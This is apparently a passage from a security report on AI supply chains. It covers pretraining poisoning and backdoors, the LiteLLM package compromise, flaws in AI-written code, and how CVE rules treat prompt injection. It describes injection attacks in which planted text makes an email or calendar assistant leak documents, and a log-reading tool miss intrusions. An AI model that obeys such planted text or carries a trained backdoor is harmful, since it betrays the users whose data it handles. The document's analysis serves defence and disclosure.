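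The results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model, because the largest model in the study is small by current standards and producing gibberish is much simpler than searching a mailbox and sending the contents to an outsider. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the German backdoor, though how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. The study is still evidence against the idea that poisoned documents become harmless if the dataset is large enough.

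Later work has shown part of how poisoned text can get from a web page into a model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites one study in which poisoned content got into realistic pipelines for collecting web text, and another which found that the trigger need not appear in the training text. It also points out that all these studies looked at what a chatbot writes. The paper examines whether poisoned web text can make an agent take a harmful action even after all of the agent's later training, which the maker of an office assistant would want to know.

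*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) says that nobody currently knows how to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models, and cites a 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived safety training. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, saw backdoors fade with further training, but the two experiments used different backdoors and different kinds of further training.

A buyer can do little to check for poisoning directly. Ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless the testers happen to use the trigger. Reading samples of the data hardly helps either. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

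Provenance records state where data came from, who collected it and what they did to it. If the aggregator also records a hash of each document, a developer can detect a split-view attack, because the replaced page will no longer match its hash. The hash doesn't help against frontrunning, because the document was already poisoned when the aggregator hashed it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI.

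The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system used and that had already been compromised. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed a token, a credential that lets a program act for an account. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the project believes the attack began with Trivy. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. In 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

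FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains how the company, which sells an AI research product, discovered the attack. A plugin running inside the Cursor programming assistant had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malware started a new Python process, which, because of a bug, set off the malware again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. One of the company's engineers investigated the crash using Claude Code, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to FutureSearch researcher Callum McMahon. More careful attackers might have collected credentials for much longer.

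PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the LiteLLM package 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM, however, puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and InfoQ reported just over 40,000 downloads. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

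PyPI's exposure time of 152 minutes is more plausible than LiteLLM's 40 minutes. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 of the 119,000 downloads, even if every user had fetched the newest version. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute, from which PyPI infers that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. This estimate assumes normal traffic that morning. The number of victims is also uncertain, because one company's automated builds can download the same package many times.

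LiteLLM removed the two versions, replaced its credentials and paused new releases. It compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found them clean. On March 30, it published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release system.

### What each check proves

The attack is a useful test of the usual controls because so many of them were relevant at once.

| Control | What it can establish | What it can't |
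|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Which parts, in which versions, the supplier says are in the product | That the list is complete, or that the parts are safe |
| Signature | That the holder of a key signed this exact file | That the file is harmless, or that nobody stole the key |
| Provenance record | Which source and build process produced the file | That nobody had tampered with the source or the build |
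| Pinned version with a hash | That today's installation has the same contents as the one somebody approved | That the approved version was sound |
| Scan | That the file matches, or doesn't match, known problems | That it has no unknown ones |

Pinning means specifying an exact version instead of the newest one. It protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, because the image's makers had pinned its dependencies. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records a hash of each package as well as its version. But anyone who first pinned LiteLLM during the attack would have locked in the malware, and a team that never updates its pins will keep old vulnerabilities.

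PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have avoided both LiteLLM versions and a malicious release of another package, telnyx, that stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. A cooldown also delays security fixes, since they arrive as new versions, so some update tools skip it for them.

Checking provenance could have exposed the false releases, since FutureSearch found no matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page. PyPI supports attestations, signed records that tie a package to the process that published it, for projects using its Trusted Publishers system. The system also replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones, which are less useful if stolen. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack. The system would be weaker against attackers who altered the build itself, which is a realistic worry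 when a compromised scanner runs there, because the malicious package would still come from the right process and have an accurate record.

LiteLLM now also signs its Docker images. It advises users to fetch the public key that verifies the signatures from one fixed commit, a permanent snapshot of its code, because an attacker who could replace the key could sign malware that passed the check.

Scanners can now recognise the two bad versions from an entry in a public database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), but the entry did not exist when the attackers uploaded them. A scanner also needs access to whatever it scans, which made one worth compromising for the attackers.

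### Connectors

A connector for an agent may combine installed code, a service on its maker's computers and descriptions of each function for the model to read. The checks above work for the installed code. If the calendar connector is a remote service, the software company can pin the small program that contacts it, but the maker can change the service at any time.

The descriptions of the connector's functions need a separate check because the model reads them. The software company can review the descriptions, store a hash of the text and set the harness to refuse the connector if the text changes. A matching hash proves that the company approved this text, but not that the functions work as described.

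A connector can also mislead an agent by leaving something out. Sheh and Geappen warn of this when a data source doesn't make context obvious to the agent. For instance, if a calendar connector passes on an invitation's text without the sender's address, the harness can't treat a stranger's invitation differently from a colleague's. Sheh and Geappen suggest that a buyer require the integrator to limit an agent to an approved list of data sources. Even when a connector has a known flaw, the parties may disagree over whose flaw it is, as they do over the running of commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors.

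### An inventory for the office assistant

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product and how they depend on each other. On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for SBOMs that cover AI. The seven groups of elements cover the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The model elements include its producer, version, hash and the earlier models it came from. The dataset elements include its origin, how it was collected and processed, and a hash.

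The guidance is voluntary. The group says an inventory "by itself is not sufficient", and organisations have to connect it to scanners and security advisories before it is very useful. The group also considered including a system's level of autonomy but decided not to give it a separate entry. This matters for agents, because an assistant that can only read mail and one that can also send it might have nearly identical inventories.

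CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from 13 other countries, covers software in general and adds no fields for AI. It asks suppliers to list transitive dependencies, issue a new inventory with each version, and state whether any missing information is unknown to them or withheld. A signature on the inventory shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is accurate or complete.

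The software company could draw up the following inventory for its customer. The right-hand column shows what the firm with 500 staff can't see, and whether the software company lacks that information or is withholding it.

| Part | What the software company can list | What the deployer can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Developer, name, version | Hash of the weights (unknown to the software company) |
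| Main model's training data | Whatever the developer has published | Full sources and any poisoning (unknown) |
| Document-search model | Repository, file format, version, hash | Most of its training data (unknown) |
| Agent framework and packages | Every version and hash, from the lock file | Nothing about versions, if the list is complete |
| Harness and standing instructions | Version, list of possible actions | Code and exact wording (withheld) |
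| Calendar connector | Maker, installed version, hash of descriptions | Code on the maker's servers (unknown) |
| Hosting | Cloud provider, main services | Detailed configuration (withheld) |
| The firm's mail, calendars and files | Which of them the assistant reads | Whether a stranger's text contains instructions |

The firm can ask about the withheld entries, and CISA says suppliers should have a process for such questions. The software company doesn't have the information for the unknown entries, but it could at least promise notice before the main model changes. Sheh and Geappen also suggest forbidding a system from silently switching to another model when its usual one is unavailable, since users would be relying on a model they hadn't chosen or tested.

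On March 24, a firm whose inventory listed LiteLLM 1.82.6 with its hash could have ruled out the malicious versions in minutes, if the list was current. If the entry had given only the name, or the inventory had left out transitive dependencies, the firm would have had to ask the software company. The list can quickly go out of date, because the assistant runs on the software company's servers and the company may update it several times a day. CISA acknowledges that issuing a new inventory with every update could overwhelm both suppliers and customers, and suggests letting customers fetch a current one through an API.

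## Checking the code that AI writes

The software company that makes the office assistant probably has a coding agent write much of its code. Suppose it asks the agent to stop planted calendar invitations by making the harness accept invitations only from approved senders. The agent writes a function that compares each sender's display name with the approved list. The feature works in every demonstration, but anyone can choose a display name, so an attacker can get through by picking an approved one.

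OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that takes messages from chat services, had a very similar flaw. Versions before 2026.2.22 accepted a match on the sender's display name when they should have checked only the fixed ID. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, links the flaw to Claude Code. Attackers can hijack a coding agent, as in the Cursor case, but an agent can also introduce a flaw like this one without an attacker's involvement, and attackers can then exploit it once the software is in use.

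### How the flaws get in

Models learn to program largely from public code, so they can reproduce insecure patterns that are common in it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human code with code from several models, using Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known insecure patterns. In one model's Java, Semgrep flagged 17,533 cases of debugging code left active, compared with 1,948 in the human code. Debugging code is normal during development, but in a finished product it may show an attacker how the system works internally.

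Code already in the project has a similar effect. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents wrote less secure server programs when the neighbouring code was insecure, and more secure ones when it was secure, than when they started from nothing. A company whose existing code is insecure should therefore expect less secure code from the same agent.

An agent may also lack information about the system around its code, as Tenzai's results on authorisation suggested. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside its folder. They found that agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. The approved-senders function has this problem because the company never specified what identifies a sender.

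### Invented package names

Models sometimes tell developers to install packages that don't exist. An attacker who finds one of these names can register it on PyPI, the Python package registry, or npm, the JavaScript one, and wait for someone to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting, a name that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

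*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats an experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, who had collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. They found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The only open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models, which had improved little, if at all, since the original experiment.

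Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented names per package mentioned, but 2.34% of its answers still contained at least one. If answers were independent, a developer who asked it for code 100 times would have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.9766^100) of receiving an invented name. Usually, installing that package would fail, but within about six months somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

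The most useful package names for an attacker are the 104 that all five models invented, because one registration could reach users of every model. Churilov accidentally left a list of these names public for six months and saw no increase in registrations, but the comparison could have detected only a large increase, from 1% to about 10.5%. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested the models without tools, so an agent that looks up each package first might do better.

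### Working code and secure code

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that completes code as a programmer types. They gave it 89 scenarios built around dangerous types of weakness, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, as *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) recounts. A 2023 replication found around 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026). Because the researchers chose risky tasks, neither rate applies to everything Copilot wrote.

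Newer studies usually run the code and report how often it works and how often it also withstands an attack. The table gives results from Wu and colleagues, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026).

| Study | Tasks | Agents | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 feature requests in open-source projects | SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
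| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities | Six, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 48 programming tasks | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The models differ, but the choice of tasks probably explains much of the spread between 25% and 87%. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities in large projects where the fix had changed many files and lines, and they never mentioned security in their instructions. A company can't treat any of these figures as the share of its own AI-written code that is vulnerable.

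Studies that give the same tasks to successive models are better evidence of whether security is catching up with functionality. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. In every family, the newest models produced working, secure code more often than the oldest. The gap between working code and secure code also narrowed in every family on at least one measure, but it did not close in any of them. For Google's flagship models, the gap did not narrow significantly when they had a single attempt at each task. The newest proprietary models also did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer errors.

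This is more hopeful than *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which cites a finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer, larger models did no better. Still, some newer models did worse on particular weaknesses, so the advice to retest after every change also applies to coding agents.

Asking for secure code helps, but not reliably. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved server programs written from scratch. With a similar instruction, the share of Claude Code's results on the 48 tasks that were secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that even hints about the particular vulnerability did not solve the problem.

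### Comparison with human programmers

The low scores in the table don't show that people write safer code than AI. Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks on which human programmers had committed vulnerable code. A fair comparison would also include tasks that people had done securely.

In an early experiment, people did the same work with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*. The assistant used codex-davinci-002, a model long since replaced. More recently, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI code was simpler than human code but had more high-severity vulnerabilities.

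Studies of real projects give less clear results. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that human bug fixes followed changes by AI agents less often than chance would predict. The paper attributes this to developers tending to give agents bug fixes and maintenance, so the result may reflect the kind of work more than its quality. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, but that share means little unless we know how much of the code people wrote. Overall, the evidence leans toward AI code having more vulnerabilities than human code, but it is not strong enough to give a dependable ratio between the two for current agents.

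### Tracing CVEs to AI

By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them rated high or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six of these vulnerabilities for January, 15 for February and at least 35 for March.

To find them, the lab starts with the commit that repaired a vulnerability and uses the project's history to find the commit that last changed the faulty lines. It then searches that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model judges whether the commit introduced the flaw. Both the tracing and the model's judgement can be wrong, according to Vibe Security Radar's description of the method.

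The count misses many cases because the lab could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories, and because developers can remove the signs of AI use. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the total was a lower bound and the real number was probably five to ten times higher. He based this partly on OpenClaw, which appeared to be largely AI-written and had more than 300 advisories but only about 20 cases with clear signs of AI use. Claude Code is prominent in the data partly because it leaves some of the clearest signatures.

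Counts of AI-linked CVEs will be harder to interpret after April 2026. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a surge in CVEs that began that month, as AI models started finding many more existing flaws. A later rise in AI-linked CVEs could mean that AI is writing more vulnerable code, or only that researchers are finding more of it.

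### Review capacity

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it merges into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

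The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Given the growth in volume, the fall in human review implies roughly nine times as many changes without it. The share of changes that people commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%, and people approved about half without comment.

The share of pull requests that were merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and developers did not later undo a larger share of them. But neither rate measures security. Reviewers decide which changes to merge, so lenient review keeps the merge rate high. Developers undo a change when they notice that something has broken, but a login page with a hidden security flaw still works normally for honest users. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat the stable rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

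### Four checks before release

Scanning comes first because it takes little enough effort to run on every change. It works best on standard faults such as SQL injection or a password left in the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test in which CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84%.

AI reviewers can find some of what scanners miss. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model identified 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%, and all eight missed the same 23. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file containing the flaw but described the wrong problem, so a developer who followed its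 advice might leave the vulnerability in place.

Before installing a new package, a company should verify that it is the one the developer needs. Checking that the name exists is not enough. Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a detector for invented names in *Names Can Hurt*, and half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A developer can compare the name with the real project's documentation and look at the package's age and source code. Lock files and three-day cooldowns don't protect a developer who picks a package that an attacker registered months ago.

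People should then review the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao recommends treating AI output like a junior developer's work, especially where it handles input or authentication. For the office assistant, that includes any code that decides which senders to trust, which documents to open or when to send mail. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can merge without human review, so that they don't skip reviews just because they are busy.

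Packaging settings also need review. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes how Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a file containing about 512,000 lines of the product's original source code. No test of the program's functions would have caught this. The development lead had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions, but that doesn't establish that AI made the packaging mistake.

The last check is a set of security tests that the coding agent did not write. If the agent misunderstands how to identify a sender, its tests will probably repeat the mistake. They might confirm that invitations with approved display names get through and that others don't, and the flawed function would pass. An independent tester would send an invitation from a stranger using an approved name.

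These tests need checking as well. When Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, they found existing security tests that checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, so adding the right comment could be enough to pass. They accepted a replacement test only if it failed on the vulnerable version of the program and passed on the repaired one. The software company could apply the same rule by keeping the flawed function and running its new test on both the flawed and repaired versions.

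### Who answers for the flaw

CVE entries identify the product that contains the faulty code. The display-name flaw is recorded as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, and it is linked to Claude Code only because Georgia Tech traced the commit. Similarly, Pearce and colleagues decided in 2021 that coordinated disclosure was unnecessary because they had found no exploitable vulnerability in Copilot itself.

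By that reasoning, the software company is responsible to its customers for the approved-senders flaw, just as it would be if an employee had written all the code. The company decided to release the code, and only it can issue a corrected version of the assistant.

The developer who commits the code is responsible to the company for checking it. An article on the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform warns that developers may feel less obliged to defend code they didn't write. A company can weaken that sense of duty further by demanding more changes than its staff have time to read. If it doubles its output target without adding reviewers, it shouldn't put all the blame for a missed flaw on the developer.

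The maker of a coding tool can change what the model tends to write, though it doesn't control what its customers release. This matters because the same mistake can recur in thousands of projects, and an attacker who finds it in one can search for it in the others. Santos de Moura and colleagues want makers to publish security scores alongside functional ones and to compare each new version with the last on each type of weakness.

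Terms of service may also divide the responsibility, and they can differ between makers and between a maker's plans. Before relying on a tool, the software company should check whether the maker promises anything in the contract about the security of generated code or leaves all the checking to the company. But the contract binds only the company and the maker, and product liability law may treat an injured customer's claim differently.

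## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability and how serious it is

The testers sent the office assistant 200 planted invitations and saw it email a document to an outsider six times. Everyone at the software company would agree that this is bad, but they might disagree about what to record. One engineer could log a vulnerability in the assistant, and another could blame the model. A third might object that every product built on a language model has this weakness, so there is nothing specific to log. The choice matters because customers and scanners look up flaws by CVE identifier, and a severity score often determines how soon anyone works on a repair.

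### Whether a model can have a vulnerability

A model's weights do nothing until other software loads them, and NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs should nearly always be assigned to that software. NVIDIA, which publishes both models and frameworks, divides the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some describe ordinary flaws in the surrounding program, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others describe tampering with weights or datasets, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain controls. The rest describe behaviour common to machine learning, such as memorising training data or being susceptible to adversarial prompts.

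NVIDIA would ask anyone proposing a CVE for a model whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because a CVE for one model's weakness to jailbreaks would give users no information beyond the fact that models can be jailbroken.

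Anthropic's browser tests make the second answer less convincing, because attack success rates ranged from 0.93% to 31.5% across models from the same developer. A customer could greatly reduce the risk by changing models, and CVE records often include such advice. But a CVE record lists each version of a product as affected or unaffected, and there is no agreed success rate at which a model counts as affected.

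NVIDIA explains why the application is at fault by comparing the model to a database during an SQL injection. The database runs the attacker's query as designed, and the mistake lies in the application that passed the query on. The comparison only partly works, because programmers can reliably separate a visitor's input from SQL commands, but nobody can do this as reliably for the text a model reads. The office assistant's maker can't clean a calendar invitation the way it would clean a search term, but it can limit what the assistant does next, for example by having the employee confirm any mail to an outside address.

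Joseph Thacker, who earns bounties by finding such flaws, looks for the bug at that later stage. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimates that about 95% of the time the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection. He describes three attacks on an assistant that reads email, all with nearly the same planted text:

- The assistant displays an image whose web address contains the stolen summary, so the victim's browser sends the summary to the attacker when it loads the image.
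- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker.
- The assistant fetches a page from the attacker's site, with the summary in the address.

Each of the three attacks needs a different fix. A company that files them all as "prompt injection" may close two as duplicates and leave those leaks open. Thacker says this has happened to him and other bounty hunters.

His remaining 5% is harder to classify. Suppose an AI tool reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes it ignore a real intrusion. The company can't fix this by removing a permission, because the tool's judgement is the product. A person could check every log entry, but then the tool would be pointless. Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability here.

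Other people judge a finding by its outcome. They consider it a vulnerability if an outsider obtains a private document, whatever mechanism caused the leak. According to the security vendor Zafran, the CVE Program's AI Working Group, which has met since August 2024, reached a similar early conclusion. An injection that only gets past a detector would generally not receive a CVE, while one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could.

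The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because looking at the outcome helps decide whether a vulnerability exists, while NVIDIA's argument is mostly about which product to name. They do conflict when something bad happens that no application developer could have prevented, as with the log reader.

### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on August 25, 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy includes only the first part. The inclusion of behaviours matters for AI because an assistant that a stranger can persuade to send out documents violates an obvious, if unwritten, policy, even if every component works as its maker intended.

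CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, apply this definition. Many are software suppliers, and others are researchers or national agencies. A CNA must not decide for or against assigning a CVE identifier solely because of the type of technology, and the rules mention AI and machine learning by name. The supplier of the product usually gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide instead. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

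One rule directly relevant to the argument about models covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. If developers have a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If they don't, a single CVE covers all of them. For models, the decision would depend on whether a developer can build a safe product on a model that sometimes follows planted text. This is largely possible for the office assistant, so the CVE would belong to the assistant. It may not be possible for the log reader, in which case one CVE for the model would make more sense. However, the rule was probably written for code libraries and protocols, and a CNA could reasonably decline to apply it to models.

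More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. In January 2025 the working group was drafting a document on the programme's position for the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE Program. By mid-year it had compiled a sample of AI-related CVEs to share with the groups responsible for weakness types and severity scores. In October, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), it presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in loading model files, and the group stressed that most issues arise in applications, not models. The Board had yet to choose between a white paper and a blog post, and the minutes record a need for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

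In 2026 the CVE Program also dealt with flaws that AI finds in other software. Participants in a July forum on the subject reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme, according to the CVE Program (2026). These flaws also prompted a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary CNA status, as reported in Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. The terms in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* are stricter than the general advice to assign a CVE when in doubt. Pilot participants should not assign one if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance.

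### Weakness types and counts

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion catalogue to CVE, describes the types of mistake behind the individual flaws that CVE identifies. Its entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which a contributor from Praetorian submitted in June 2024. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. This attributes the weakness mostly to the application's design, although the entry notes that a developer can also introduce it by training a model without malicious inputs in mind.

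CWE-1427 may be the wrong label for the office assistant. Under its guidance, another label could fit better when a product takes text from third parties it should not have trusted, as in an indirect injection, or when the root cause is a jailbreak. For this or a similar reason, one CVE for the open-source tool DeepSeek-Reasonix carries both CWE-1427 and an older label for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

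Only 29 CVEs cite CWE-1427, so searching for that label will miss most AI flaws. Many of these flaws fit older weakness types. Cisco describes how the CWE catalogue gained AI examples under SQL injection, code injection and path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder).

Maugeri (2025) made a wider count in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examining about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. He classed 1.57% of them, roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of the total were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and 0.52%, roughly 670, involved attacks on the AI itself. The number of these adversarial cases began to rise in 2024.

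A system of several AI agents classified the CVEs, with one part criticising another's decisions. If the system wrongly labelled even one in 200 of the 126,000 unrelated CVEs as adversarial, it would add 630 false cases, nearly as many as it reported in total. The true share could also be higher, since many CVE descriptions are too brief to show that an AI was involved.

The security firm Expel counted more than 1,250 CVEs across the products of 50 AI vendors. It was tracking 50 for Claude and found the exposure "entirely in the agentic tooling layer", with none in the models. This fits NVIDIA's view but can't confirm it, because if the people who assign CVEs already believe that models shouldn't have them, the catalogue will contain very few for models, however secure or insecure the models are.

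### Four findings

GitLab, a platform for software projects, had a flaw much like the office assistant's. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists GitLab as the affected product, along with the versions that need updating. NVIDIA would presumably accept this, as would anyone who judges by outcome. They could still disagree about how many flaws to count in such a case. Under the CVE rules, flaws that developers can fix independently should have separate identifiers, so Thacker's three leaks would get three, while someone who placed the fault in the model would count one flaw.

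A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon would probably not receive a CVE, because the attacker gains no access to anyone's data or systems and the rules advise against counting ways around defences that are "inherently imperfect". NVIDIA agrees, though it still wants the application to detect such prompts. Under *FLARE-AI*'s definition, the jailbreak is a flaw because it breaches a safety policy. The developer may consider it far more serious than a leaked calendar, even though a CVE is the wrong record for it.

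The same kind of prompt can produce an ordinary vulnerability when the model has tools. GCVE, another public database, lists a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass the human consent step and run the attacker's code on the host machine. Amazon assigned the CVE itself and fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. A more debatable CVE covers a prompt that makes a product called OpsTree REMS reveal its hidden instructions. The logged-in user learns how the assistant works, and the only harm listed in the record is that this would help with later attacks.

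Whether a backdoored model file should get its own CVE depends on where the backdoor is. If opening the file runs code because of a bug in the framework, as with the PyTorch flaw, the framework gets the CVE, whatever the weights contain. If somebody trained a hidden behaviour into the weights, this is the one grey area that NVIDIA recognises. An identifier would help users because they can identify and remove the specific poisoned file, but NVIDIA still thinks supply-chain controls are often the better answer.

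The CVE rules allow a CNA to treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, but forbid this for general-purpose malicious code. A well-known model with altered weights could therefore qualify, while a model that a criminal built and uploaded as a trap might not. The compromised Trivy scanner, through which attackers seem to have reached LiteLLM, is a precedent from ordinary software. It has its own identifier, CVE-2026-33634, under the heading of embedded malicious code. If a backdoored model had a similar record, a firm with model hashes in its inventory could use that record within minutes.

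The fourth finding, the invented test result in Sheh and Geappen's medical summary, involves no attacker. NVIDIA would call it a statistical behaviour, and the CVE rules would probably exclude it too. Judging by outcome would include it only if other harms count as well as leaked data.

Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem in a machine-learning model, unlike a conventional bug, has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. One invented result in a summary shows that the system can make a mistake, but a rate, such as one in 500 summaries of a certain kind, lets the developer measure whether a repair works. Cattell and Ghosh also want disclosure to cover bias and other failures outside security. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* sets out the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for such flaws, but describes the adapted process as mostly untested.

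### What a CVSS score measures

A CVSS base score combines the damage from a successful attack with the ease of carrying it out. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the two parts are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other letters stand for the attack vector (0.85 over a network), attack complexity (0.77 for low, 0.44 for high), privileges required (0.85 for none) and user interaction (0.85 for none, 0.62 if a user must act). The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

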